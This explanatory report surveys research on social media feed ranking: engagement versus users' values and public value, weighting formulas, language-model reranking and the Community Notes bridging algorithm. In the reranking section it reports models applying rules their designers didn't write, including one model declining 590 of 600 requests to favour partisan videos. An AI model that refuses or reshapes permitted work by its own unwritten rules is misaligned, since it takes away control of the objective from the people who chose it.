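*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch using people's general values instead of their opinions of single posts. The study recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and compared the importance each person gave to 19 values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature, with the values that a language model detected in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the person followed, but −0.15 for the values that the ranking made more prominent. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans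 (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this mismatch. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, probably because people often reply to object. X gave a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like, so its model may have learned to show people posts they disagreed with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. If they are right, a company could reduce the mismatch by changing a few weights while still ranking by engagement.

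*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults who curated their own news feeds, found a wider gap. The participants' feeds resembled an engagement-maximising order less than randomly shuffled feeds did. Unlike the feeds that Milli and colleagues built, they did not screen out opposing political views, though this may be partly because 30% of the people interviewed were political independents. It is still unclear whether ranking by stated preferences narrows the range of political views people see.

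Stated preferences also have weaknesses. Cunningham writes that users often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time. Answers also depend on wording. Asking users whether a post makes them angry gets different results from asking whether it would make people angry. Some platforms have tried several wordings until they found one whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures. Cunningham and colleagues observe that platforms can use an innocuous question this way to justify a more controversial demotion. The company then appears to be following its users, although it chose the question that supports its own view of quality.

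### Engagement and quality

Engagement measures a user's immediate reaction, which is a good guide to the quality of a joke but a poor guide to the truth of a factual claim. Cunningham illustrates the problem by comparing an honest publisher, who runs the most clickable true headline, with a dishonest one, who runs the most clickable headline whether or not it is true. The dishonest publisher has more headlines to choose from, so it will usually get more clicks. The most-clicked headlines will therefore be false more often than average, even if readers have no preference for falsehood. Readers learn to distrust exciting headlines, but they keep clicking on some because such headlines are sometimes true.

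Leaked and published data from Facebook fit this account. An internal analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to rate as low quality on the company's own scale. In 2020, users rated the posts that reached the most people "bad for the world" more often than other posts. The Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, checked Facebook's lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links in 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% failed basic tests, such as coming from an identifiable account or containing original material.

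Such figures can exaggerate the conflict. Suppose quality and engagement are unrelated among all available posts, and the platform penalises low quality. A bad post then needs unusually high predicted engagement to reach a feed, so the bad posts people see will be more engaging than the good ones. Cunningham and colleagues accept this point, but say workshop participants often had enough evidence to infer a real negative relationship, especially for political and health posts.

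Over longer periods, the conflict between quality and the company's interests often disappears. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced activity within weeks but increased it later. When Facebook removed the quality terms from its ranking for some users, their activity rose within weeks and later fell. Most of that effect came from two terms, one against clickbait and one against "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. Similarly, when YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone in 2012 and began to count watch time, clicks fell at first, but more users came back in the long run.

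Those results are old and come from the companies themselves, but newer evidence from Meta supports them. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people who had just watched recommended videos how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like a particular one. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, predicted whether someone would come back the next day better than likes, comments and other engagement did. When Meta added predicted answers to the ranking, engagement, retention and content quality all rose in a 14-day test. But the question still measures what is good for Meta, and two weeks is too short to show a reversal like the one Facebook saw after two years.

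For similar reasons, practitioners writing in Lawfare dispute the idea that companies care only about engagement. They argue that a company has to keep its platform healthy if it wants the platform to last. This is plausible for clickbait, which disappoints the people who click on it. It is less convincing when users enjoy a post that harms someone else.

### Effects on other people

A feed could please all its users, both immediately and on reflection, and still harm people who don't use it. For example, a false rumour about a minority group may entertain everyone who reads it and lead to an attack on someone who has no account.

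Researchers have studied political hostility more than any other kind of harm. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), found that users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. This is a correlation from the years before the 2020 election, and it doesn't show whether such posts change how people feel or vote.

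Meta's experiments during that election tested whether the feed changes political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly moved some users to chronological feeds and left the rest on the normal ones. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public policy school where Guess works, gives the numbers as about 23,000 users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, all of whom had consented. People in the chronological group saw more political posts and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil ones. After three months they did not differ significantly from the others in political knowledge, opinions on issues or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Two companion experiments reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and they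 didn't change political attitudes either, as Guess discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

Gauthier and colleagues then ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid American users to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

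As on Facebook, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but switching it on moved people towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of questions about policy and current events. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, positively. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

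The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people continuing to follow accounts they discovered through the algorithm. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more conservative posts. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

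Other explanations are possible, since people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey missed. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and X has since replaced its ranking system. A shift towards conservative opinions isn't in itself against the public interest, any more than a liberal one would be. The finding matters here because opinions about a war and a prosecution have consequences for people outside the platform, and a user's clicks contain no information about those consequences.

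The null results on polarisation rule out less than people often assume. Guess and colleagues could detect a change in affective polarisation only if it was at least about 0.03 standard deviations. In the United States, affective polarisation grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over the four decades to 2020, or less than 0.03 a year. Even if feeds had caused all that growth, three months without the algorithm would have made a difference of less than 0.01, too small for the experiment to detect. Feeds almost certainly didn't cause all of it, since the rise began long before social media and was fastest for many years among the groups least likely to be online.

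An experiment of this kind also changes only some users' feeds. Suppose politicians have learned that insults spread further and have become ruder as a result. People with chronological feeds hear the ruder politicians too, on television as well as online, and vote in the same elections. The difference between the two groups could then be zero even if the algorithm had changed politics a great deal. Neither study surveyed people who don't use the platforms. An average can also hide large effects on a few people. As Cunningham and colleagues note, an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

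The studies provide good evidence that moving one person to a chronological feed for a few months does little to change how that person feels about the other party. They don't show what a feed designed for some public value would do. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge and an experiment on Bluesky have tested that more directly.

### How much of the conflict is short-term?

If clickbait and false headlines were the whole problem, a company could solve much of it by being more patient. Cunningham shows how a company would weigh engagement against quality if it cared only about bringing users back. Let *E* be the correlation between a post's predicted engagement and its effect on retention, *Q* the correlation between its quality and that effect, and *c* the correlation between engagement and quality. If all the scores are on the same scale and follow bell curves together, the best weights are

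- for engagement, (*E* − *c* × *Q*) / (1 − *c*²)
- for quality, (*Q* − *c* × *E*) / (1 − *c*²)

With invented values of *E* = 0.3, *Q* = 0.1 and *c* = −0.3, the weights are 0.36 for engagement and 0.21 for quality. Quality gets more than half as much weight as engagement, although its correlation with retention is only a third as large, because bad posts score too high on engagement and the quality score corrects for this.

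Suppose the trait is hostility instead of quality, and hostile posts get more engagement, so that *c* = +0.3. If the correlation with retention is still 0.1, the weight on hostility is (0.1 − 0.09) / 0.91, or about 0.01. A company that wanted only to bring users back would have no reason to demote hostile posts, however long it waited.

Cunningham thinks real platforms are often in this position. He groups abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics with nudity and bad language as "sensitive" content, and writes that demoting it often reduces retention. Users also tend to express fairly positive attitudes towards it in surveys. He offers little public evidence for the effect on retention, and his summary table lists the correlation as zero rather than positive. An experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that demoting hostile political posts did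 not reduce the number of likes and shares. The commercial cost of demoting hostility may therefore be small, but nobody has shown that patience alone would make companies demote it.

Ranking by engagement seems to conflict with the public interest over misleading and disappointing posts mainly when it rewards short-term engagement. It conflicts with users' values partly because it counts angry replies as a sign of interest. Ranking by retention or satisfaction surveys instead would not resolve the conflict over hostility and effects on non-users, because neither measures what happens to other people.

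Companies already demote some sensitive content for reasons other than engagement, including moral ones and pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and their own staff. Cunningham estimates that moderation often makes up around 5% of a platform's total costs, although sensitive content typically changes retention by 0.1% or less. Platforms often demote this content indirectly. For example, a platform may demote posts that are shared in a pattern common in hate speech, even though it could use the same data to identify the hate speech itself. Cunningham argues that companies do this because they don't want to be seen judging what their users say.

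## How can a public value be written into a ranking formula?

Even a company willing to judge its users' posts openly would have to express that judgement as a number its ranking formula can use. Turning a phrase such as "being informed about local affairs" into a number takes several steps, and people can reasonably disagree about each one.

The first step is to choose the value. Stray and colleagues drew up a list from AI ethics documents, BBC user research, well-being metrics and other sources, then revised it with about 40 members of Partnership on AI. The list includes privacy, safety, self-expression, civic engagement, environmental sustainability and tradition. These values often conflict. Letting people say whatever they like can leave others feeling threatened. A platform that infers a user is ill could offer useful information early, but the user may have wanted to keep the illness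 private. Someone with an eating disorder may ask for dieting videos that could harm them. To keep users informed about local affairs, a platform has to know where they live, and someone who has muted all news may still need to hear about a flood.

### From a value to a score

A platform that wants residents to be informed about local affairs needs a definition of "informed" that someone could check by observation. It might count residents as informed if they can answer seven out of ten questions about the past month's decisions and events in their town, such as a school closure, a new bus route or a flood risk. Because this definition concerns knowledge, attending every council meeting isn't enough to count as informed. The definition also depends on who writes the questions, since a tenant and a shopkeeper would probably ask about different things.

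The next step is to find a proxy for this knowledge that the software can estimate for each post. One obvious proxy is whether the post gives accurate, timely information that affects people in the user's town. Stray and colleagues mention three possible reasons for showing someone a news story: the person has expressed interest in the topic, is affected by the events, or could help other people. In 2022 they wrote that designers had yet to turn such ideas into effective algorithms. The proxy for local affairs also assumes that feeds now contain too little local information and that people would be better informed if they saw more. Both assumptions could be false, because people may already hear the news from their neighbours or may scroll past it without learning anything.

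The platform then has to measure the proxy. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public-service value and lifespan, which is feasible for a newsroom but not for a platform with billions of posts. Users could say whether a post told them something new about their town, but few will answer and many won't know whether the information was true. The usual solution, as with user surveys, is to have people label a small sample of posts and train a model on the labels. Language models have made this easier, because the platform can give them the same instructions it gives the human raters.

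### Four ways to use the score

In the three-post example, the angry post (A) had an engagement score of 1.10, the flood warning (B) 0.50 and the friend's photo (C) 0.60. Suppose each post also has a public-value score for local information, from 0 to 1. The angry post is about national politics and gets 0.1. The flood warning gets 0.9. The photo shows the queue at the town's new recycling centre and gets 0.4.

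The simplest method adds a weighted term to the formula:

Score = engagement + λ × public-value score

The Greek letter λ (lambda) is the weight on public value.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | A, C, B |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 | B, A, C |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.30 | 1.40 | B, C, A |

The flood warning scores 0.10 lower than the photo on engagement and 0.5 higher on public value, so it ranks above the photo when λ exceeds 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2. It ranks above the angry post when λ exceeds 0.60 / 0.8 = 0.75. The photo ranks above the angry post when λ exceeds about 1.67.

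λ works as a price. It is the amount of predicted engagement that the platform will give up for one more unit of public value. In this example a click has a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10, so at λ = 0.75 a full unit of public value is worth as much as a 75% chance of a click, a 15% chance of a comment or a 7.5% chance of a share. The price also depends on the scale. If raters scored posts from 0 to 100 instead, the same policy would have a λ of 0.0075, so a company that published only its λ would reveal very little.

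A second method sets a minimum total public-value score for the whole feed. If there is room for two of the three posts, the platform shows the most engaging pair whose scores add up to at least that minimum.

| Pair | Total engagement | Total public value |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.70 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.60 | 1.0 |
| B and C | 1.10 | 1.3 |

With no minimum for public value, the platform shows A and C. A minimum of 0.8 makes it show A and B instead, which lowers engagement by 0.10 and raises public value by 0.5, a loss of 0.2 units of engagement per unit of public value. A minimum of 1.2 makes it show B and C, which lowers engagement by a further 0.50 and raises public value by a further 0.3, a loss of about 1.67 per unit. These two rates are among the thresholds from the weighted formula. A minimum of 0.8 selects the same pair as any λ between 0.2 and 1.67, so a company that adopts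 that minimum has accepted a trade-off in that range, even if nobody there has calculated it. With hundreds of candidate posts and a long feed, the range usually shrinks to almost a single number.

A fixed weight sets how much engagement the platform will give up for each local post, so the amount of local information in the feed varies with the supply of posts. A fixed minimum guarantees that amount, but the engagement given up to meet it varies. During a flood, the platform may meet the minimum without giving up any engagement, because people are clicking on local news anyway. In a quiet week, in a town without a newspaper, it may have to displace many posts that people would enjoy to make room for parking notices. A minimum also has to take account of position, or the platform could meet it at the bottom of the feed, much as American radio stations met their quotas in the "graveyard hours".

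A platform can reserve the first place, or one in every ten, for posts above some public-value score, much as X lifts one post from a small account to around fifteenth place. If the first place requires a score of 0.8, the flood warning displaces the angry post, and the platform gives up 0.60 of engagement there for 0.8 of public value. That is again 0.75 of engagement per unit of public value. Outsiders can check a reserved place more easily than a weight, since they only have to look at the feed. However, small scoring errors matter a great deal near the cut-off, because a post that scores 0.81 can take the top place while one that scores 0.79 gets no help.

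The fourth method is to rank posts by engagement and then have a second program reorder them. This program can compare posts with one another, as X's adjustments for repeated authors and similar posts do, but it can't add posts. If the software that gathers candidate posts doesn't retrieve the flood warning because the user doesn't follow the council, no value of λ will put it in the feed.

### Choosing λ and checking the result

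Experiments can measure the effects of a given λ. For example, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 might reduce the platform's daily visits by 1% and help the average resident answer one more quiz question in ten. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile cannot be settled by experiment, because it depends on how much local knowledge matters compared with whatever people got from the lost visits.

Some methods calculate weights from data, but they still need an initial value judgement. Cunningham's formula for the best weight on quality assumes that the goal is to bring users back. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) inferred how different actions on Twitter relate to a post's value by linking them all to one "anchor", the rarely used "see less often" button. The researchers chose the anchor, and data from millions of users determined the rest. They also declined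 to report the effect on engagement, reasoning that engagement can't test a measure meant to differ from it. Stray and colleagues conclude that there is no value-neutral way to make such trade-offs. Even if users voted on λ, someone would have to choose the options and decide whose votes counted.

The last step is to check whether residents know more, as the definition requires. The feed's average public-value score is poor evidence of this, because it rises almost automatically with λ. A better test would be to change the ranking in some randomly chosen towns but not others, and give the quiz to residents of both, including people who don't use the platform. If knowledge doesn't improve, either the proxy or one of the assumptions behind it was probably wrong. If it does improve, the platform still has to keep its own later decisions from undoing the change. Stray and colleagues report that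 product teams often set a numerical "guardrail", a limit on how far any later change may reduce the metric.

### A score from political science

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned democratic values into a score for social media posts. To avoid inventing their own definition, they used a survey scale that political scientists had developed to measure eight anti-democratic attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The scale measures people's attitudes, so they adapted it to posts by asking how far a post would promote each attitude in its audience. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each attitude, then added the ratings to give each post a total from 8 to 24. Their agreement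 was high, at 0.895 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

In March 2023, the researchers recruited 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned them to one of six versions of a mock feed, or to no feed. People who saw a feed read 60 posts. Everyone then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100. The table compares each group's hostility with that of people whose feed ranked posts by likes, comments and shares.

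| Feed | Difference in hostility (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced with others | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Balance of left and right | −1.0 (not significant) |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom of the feed reduced hostility without reducing reading time, and participants didn't see it as a threat to free speech, although they did see the warnings that way. But showing the newest posts first worked about as well, and people who read nothing were the least hostile, though not significantly less so than people with the re-ranked feed. The experiment therefore provides better evidence against ranking by popularity than for ranking by the democratic score.

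None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat. That measure is arguably closer to the value in the paper's title than warmth towards the other party is. Participants also answered immediately after reading a feed that was entirely political. Earlier studies that Jia and colleagues cite found that only about 2% of posts on Facebook and 6% on Twitter are political, so the same score would apply to far fewer posts in an ordinary feed.

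The researchers then gave their rating instructions to GPT-4, a language model. They used about half of the posts to refine the wording and the rest to test it. The model's totals correlated with the human totals at 0.75. In a second experiment, with 558 people, average hostility was 69.3 for the feed ranked by GPT-4, 69.0 for the feed ranked by hand, and 74.8 for the popular posts.

GPT-4's ratings correlated well with the researchers' overall, but on one of the eight attitudes, support for undemocratic practices, the two agreed slightly less than chance would predict. The researchers had given 99% of the test posts the lowest rating, and GPT-4 matched them on only 72.5%, so a program that always answered "1" would have done better. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such posts, but the instructions may also have contributed. Under them, a post gets a 2 if it contains partisan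 name-calling or exaggeration, even when it supports nothing undemocratic, and a 3 if it supports an undemocratic practice and also contains both. GPT-4 may have applied the rule for a 2 more literally than the researchers did.

A calm, courteous post urging governors to ignore the courts doesn't fit any of the three ratings. The total therefore partly measures tone, and politely worded authoritarian posts could rank well. The formula may also demote legitimate protest, because it penalizes animosity and, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, anger can be an appropriate response to injustice.

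### Nineteen values and nineteen weights

A score for one value ignores the values that conflict with it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tried to account for these conflicts by using 19 values devised by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, the same set used in the study that found a mismatch between X's feed and its users. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones, such as caring and achievement, on opposite sides.

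A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is

*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₉*v*₁₉

where *v* is the post's rating on a value and *w* is the user's weight for it. The weights set rates of exchange between values. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security 0.25, a post needs a rating of 4 on security to match a rating of 1 on tradition. The formula has no engagement term, but it reorders posts that X's algorithm has already selected, so engagement still has a large influence on what people see.

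To test whether people could see the difference, the researchers showed 141 American users of X two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to the user, and asked which contained more of that value. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right in 90% of trials when the feed was ranked by caring, but did no better than chance when it was ranked by avoiding upsetting other people. In a second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more than one. Among people free to use all 19 sliders, the resulting order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1).

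These results show that the weights have a visible effect. They don't show that anyone was better off or would keep using such a feed, since each participant tried it in a single session. The drop to 62% is also a problem for the idea of control, because people can't sensibly adjust weights whose effects they can't see. A public body that set one list of weights for everybody would have the same problem.

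The scale also gives 0 both to posts that have nothing to do with a value and to posts that contradict it. A football result and an attack on nature conservation would both get 0 for protecting nature, so a user who gave nature the maximum weight still couldn't rank the attack below the football result. No set of values is likely to cover everything a platform might want to promote, either. Being informed about local affairs, for example, isn't among the 19. The closest value may be the safety and stability of society, which would cover the flood warning but probably not the new bus route.

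### Whose labels?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of human raters. On average, the model was 0.95 points away from the raters' average, while an individual rater was 1.07 points away from the average of the others. This comparison doesn't show how much the raters agreed with one another.

In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from X on Schwartz's 19 values, after training and a short test. The raters agreed very little about which values a post expressed. One post said that not every disability is visible. All its raters thought it expressed concern for everyone's equality and none thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. The table shows how closely two sets of ratings agreed on the order of the 19 values in a post, from most to least expressed, where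 1 would be the same order and 0 no relationship.

| One person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| Another person's | 0.20 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.29 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.33 |

The measure penalizes small differences heavily, because most ratings are 0 and a slight change to one can rearrange much of the order. The comparisons are therefore more informative than the levels, and they suggest that no single set of labels is simply correct. For eight of the 19 values, how much raters cared about the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were more likely than other people to see humility and the protection of nature. A platform that changed its raters would change its scores, even with the same instructions.

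The adjusted model needs only 25 answers from each person. It works well for users who want more of what they themselves regard as caring, but less well for a public value. If every user's score for local information reflected that user's own idea of what counts, the platform would no longer apply a common standard. Training on posts that raters agree about does produce a common standard, but the model then learns least about disputed posts, where the choice of standard matters most. For local affairs, the platform would also have to choose between raters who live in the town, who know why a closed bridge matters, and outsiders, who have no stake in the argument over replacing it.

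### Objectives in words

A language model can also rank posts without a formula. The designer writes down the objective, gives the model a list of candidates and asks for a better order. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this on YouTube recommendations in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. Automated accounts had replayed the viewing histories of American adults from 2021 and 2022 to find out what YouTube would recommend after each video. The researchers kept 9,848 stretches of viewing that included a lot of political content, each with ten watched videos and about 30 recommendations. They then gave three language models short summaries of the videos.

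One set of instructions called only for videos that matched the person's recent viewing. The other also called for a broader range of topics and political views, and for ranking conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. For people whose viewing leaned right, the table gives the probability that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above a randomly chosen other video. The researchers had too few left-leaning histories for reliable estimates.

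| Order | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Match recent viewing | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Match, broaden and demote | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Two of the three models moved such videos up the list under the first instructions, but all three moved them below where YouTube had put them under the second. Relevance then improved less. The probability that a video on the viewer's main topics ranked above one on other topics was 0.51 in YouTube's order, 0.57 to 0.61 under the first instructions, and 0.54 or 0.55 under the second. The request for broader political views had less effect. It made the top of the list more varied than the first instructions did, but not detectably more varied than YouTube's order.

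Written objectives are easy to read and change, and a citizen could probably follow an argument about them more easily than one about nineteen weights. But they don't show how much weight the public value gets against other goals. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini demoted extreme videos slightly and GPT-5.6 Sol demoted them heavily, at about the same level of topical relevance. Each model in effect set its own λ, which nobody had chosen and which could change when the company updated the model. Models may also apply rules that the designer didn't write. In a side experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests to favour partisan videos.

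The labels behind these results are also uncertain. Two people who classified 300 videos agreed only moderately about which were conspiratorial or extreme (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ghasemian and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the rest, but 38% of the videos it flagged were not problematic according to the final human decisions. Nobody watched the re-ranked lists, so the study measures what the models promoted but not how viewers were affected.

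### What a post's score leaves out

Some public values depend on the whole feed rather than on individual posts. Suppose a second news outlet publishes the same flood warning, with the same scores. At λ = 1 both warnings get 1.40 and take the first two places, ahead of the angry post at 1.20 and the photo at 1.00. But someone who has read the first warning learns almost nothing from the second. If a re-ranking program lowers the repeat's public-value score from 0.9 to 0.1, its total falls to 0.60 and it drops to last place. The correct public-value score of the second warning therefore depends on what is above it in the feed. Stray and colleagues note that scoring whole lists is more complicated and takes more computation than scoring single items.

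Other effects build up over weeks. One diet video may be harmless, but a steady stream of them could hurt someone with an eating disorder. Stray and colleagues describe a method that uses each user's sequence of recommendations to identify the users with the largest share of unhealthy items, then penalises the algorithm according to how large those shares are. In a demonstration, it reduced the share of unhealthy items both for those users and on average. A platform could treat local information similarly by focusing on the residents who see least of it, rather than on the average, which can rise when people who are already well informed see more.

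Publishers will also change what they post once they learn that local information ranks higher. Some will report more on the council, and others will add a town's name to stories that have little to do with the town. Stray and colleagues compare this to teachers who teach to the test, an example of Goodhart's law. A score that predicts residents' knowledge well at first may predict it badly a year later, so the platform would have to keep repeating the quiz and retraining the model.

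The total score also does not measure how information spreads through a town. Showing the flood warning once to each of 1,000 households adds as much to the total as showing it ten times to each of 100, although the first reaches ten times as many households. The platform cannot tell from any single post's score whether residents who disagree about the town's flood defences have seen the same facts, because that depends on what is in all of their feeds.

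## Can agreement across divides, or diversity, stand in for the public interest?

A platform that scores posts for local information or anti-democratic attitudes has to judge what its users say. Two other proxies seem to avoid most of that work. Bridging ranks an item higher when people who usually disagree approve of it, whatever it contains. Diversity measures compare the mix of topics or voices in a whole feed with a target mix, without rating the quality of any single item.

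### The argument for bridging

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, argue that because attention brings money and power, a feed ranked by engagement rewards people for being sensational. People who write politicians' online messages report that they need inflammatory language to compete. A feed ranked by bridging would reward a politician for a post that the other side's supporters respected. In economic terms, Ovadya and Thorburn want to subsidise such posts to offset the harm that divisive ones do to other people. They aim for mutual understanding and trust rather than agreement, so a reader could approve of the way an opponent argues and still vote against them.

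They discuss three patterns that a platform could look for in its data:

- diverse approval, where people who normally disagree both like an item;
- responses that don't split into two opposed camps;
- exposure diversity, where people see items from sources they don't usually see.

They doubt that exposure diversity works, because some research suggests that indiscriminately showing people their opponents' posts can make relations worse. They consider diverse approval particularly promising but admit that the evidence for all three is limited. None of the patterns depends on what a post says, so a platform can look for them in any language.

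The simplest way to measure diverse approval is to sort people into groups and rank each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes using this method with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other accept a statement, it scores 10%. A statement that 60% of one group and 55% of the other accept scores 55% and ranks higher, although if the groups are the same size, its average approval is only slightly better.

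### How Community Notes chooses a note

X's Community Notes, the best-known bridging system, works without fixed groups. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone, directly under the post, if it passes a test. During the pilot, which began in January 2021, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". The company replaced that rule with bridging in March 2022, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri's *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

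Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the paper by the Twitter staff who built the system, give the model behind it:

Predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software has no labels for who is on the left or the right. It counts "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, then finds the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings. People who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoint numbers. The product of a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. X scores a note by its general helpfulness, the part of its appeal that viewpoints don't explain, and the threshold is 0.40.

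Suppose that 80% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20% have −1, and that the overall mean and everyone's leniency are zero.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Viewpoint | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rating from raters at +1 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Predicted rating from raters at −1 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average over all raters | 0.64 | 0.56 |

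Note 1's average is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.64. (Real ratings can't be negative, but a fitted model's predictions can.) Note 1 wins a plain vote because the larger camp rates it so highly. Bridging picks note 2, whose general helpfulness is above 0.40, and leaves note 1 unpublished. With camps of equal size, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.5, so note 1 leads only because one camp supplied more of the raters. It wins the plain vote whenever the +1 camp makes up more than 75% of raters.

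It is harder to separate helpfulness from viewpoint when only one camp has rated a note. Suppose that many raters at +1 have all called a note helpful and nobody at −1 has seen it. Any helpfulness and viewpoint values that add up to 1 fit those ratings equally well. The software breaks the tie with a penalty of 0.15 × helpfulness² + 0.03 × viewpoint², which penalizes helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. The smallest penalty comes from a helpfulness of 0.17 and a viewpoint of 0.83, so the software attributes most of the praise to viewpoint and the note fails. If just as many raters at −1 then call it helpful too, the only good fit is a helpfulness of about 1 and a viewpoint of about 0.

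In a Twitter survey from December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The team also used that survey to select its algorithm, and this tends to overstate the selected algorithm's effect. In a new survey the following April, the reduction for bridging was 26%.

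The penalty also makes the system slow. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it now has the same effect as giving every new note about nine ratings of zero helpfulness:

General helpfulness = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is their average after the software has subtracted the effects of leniency and viewpoint. A note with an *r* of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an *r* of 0.5 needs 36. This keeps X from publishing a note because of a few early ratings or the ratings of a small group of friends. An odd side effect is that a mildly favourable rating can lower a note's score, because it raises the count proportionally more than it raises the total of the adjusted ratings.

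### What gets published

Most notes are never published. Laprevotte puts the published share at 9%. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports 10.85% from data up to June 2026, and its figure is probably higher because it excludes notes with fewer than five ratings. For notes in Greek the share was only 7.76%, because they attracted fewer ratings. After adjustment for the number of ratings per note, the Greek share rose to 11.68%. Meta built its own version from X's public code and reported in September 2025 that it published about 6% of notes. A year later it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step towards replacing its professional fact-checkers there.

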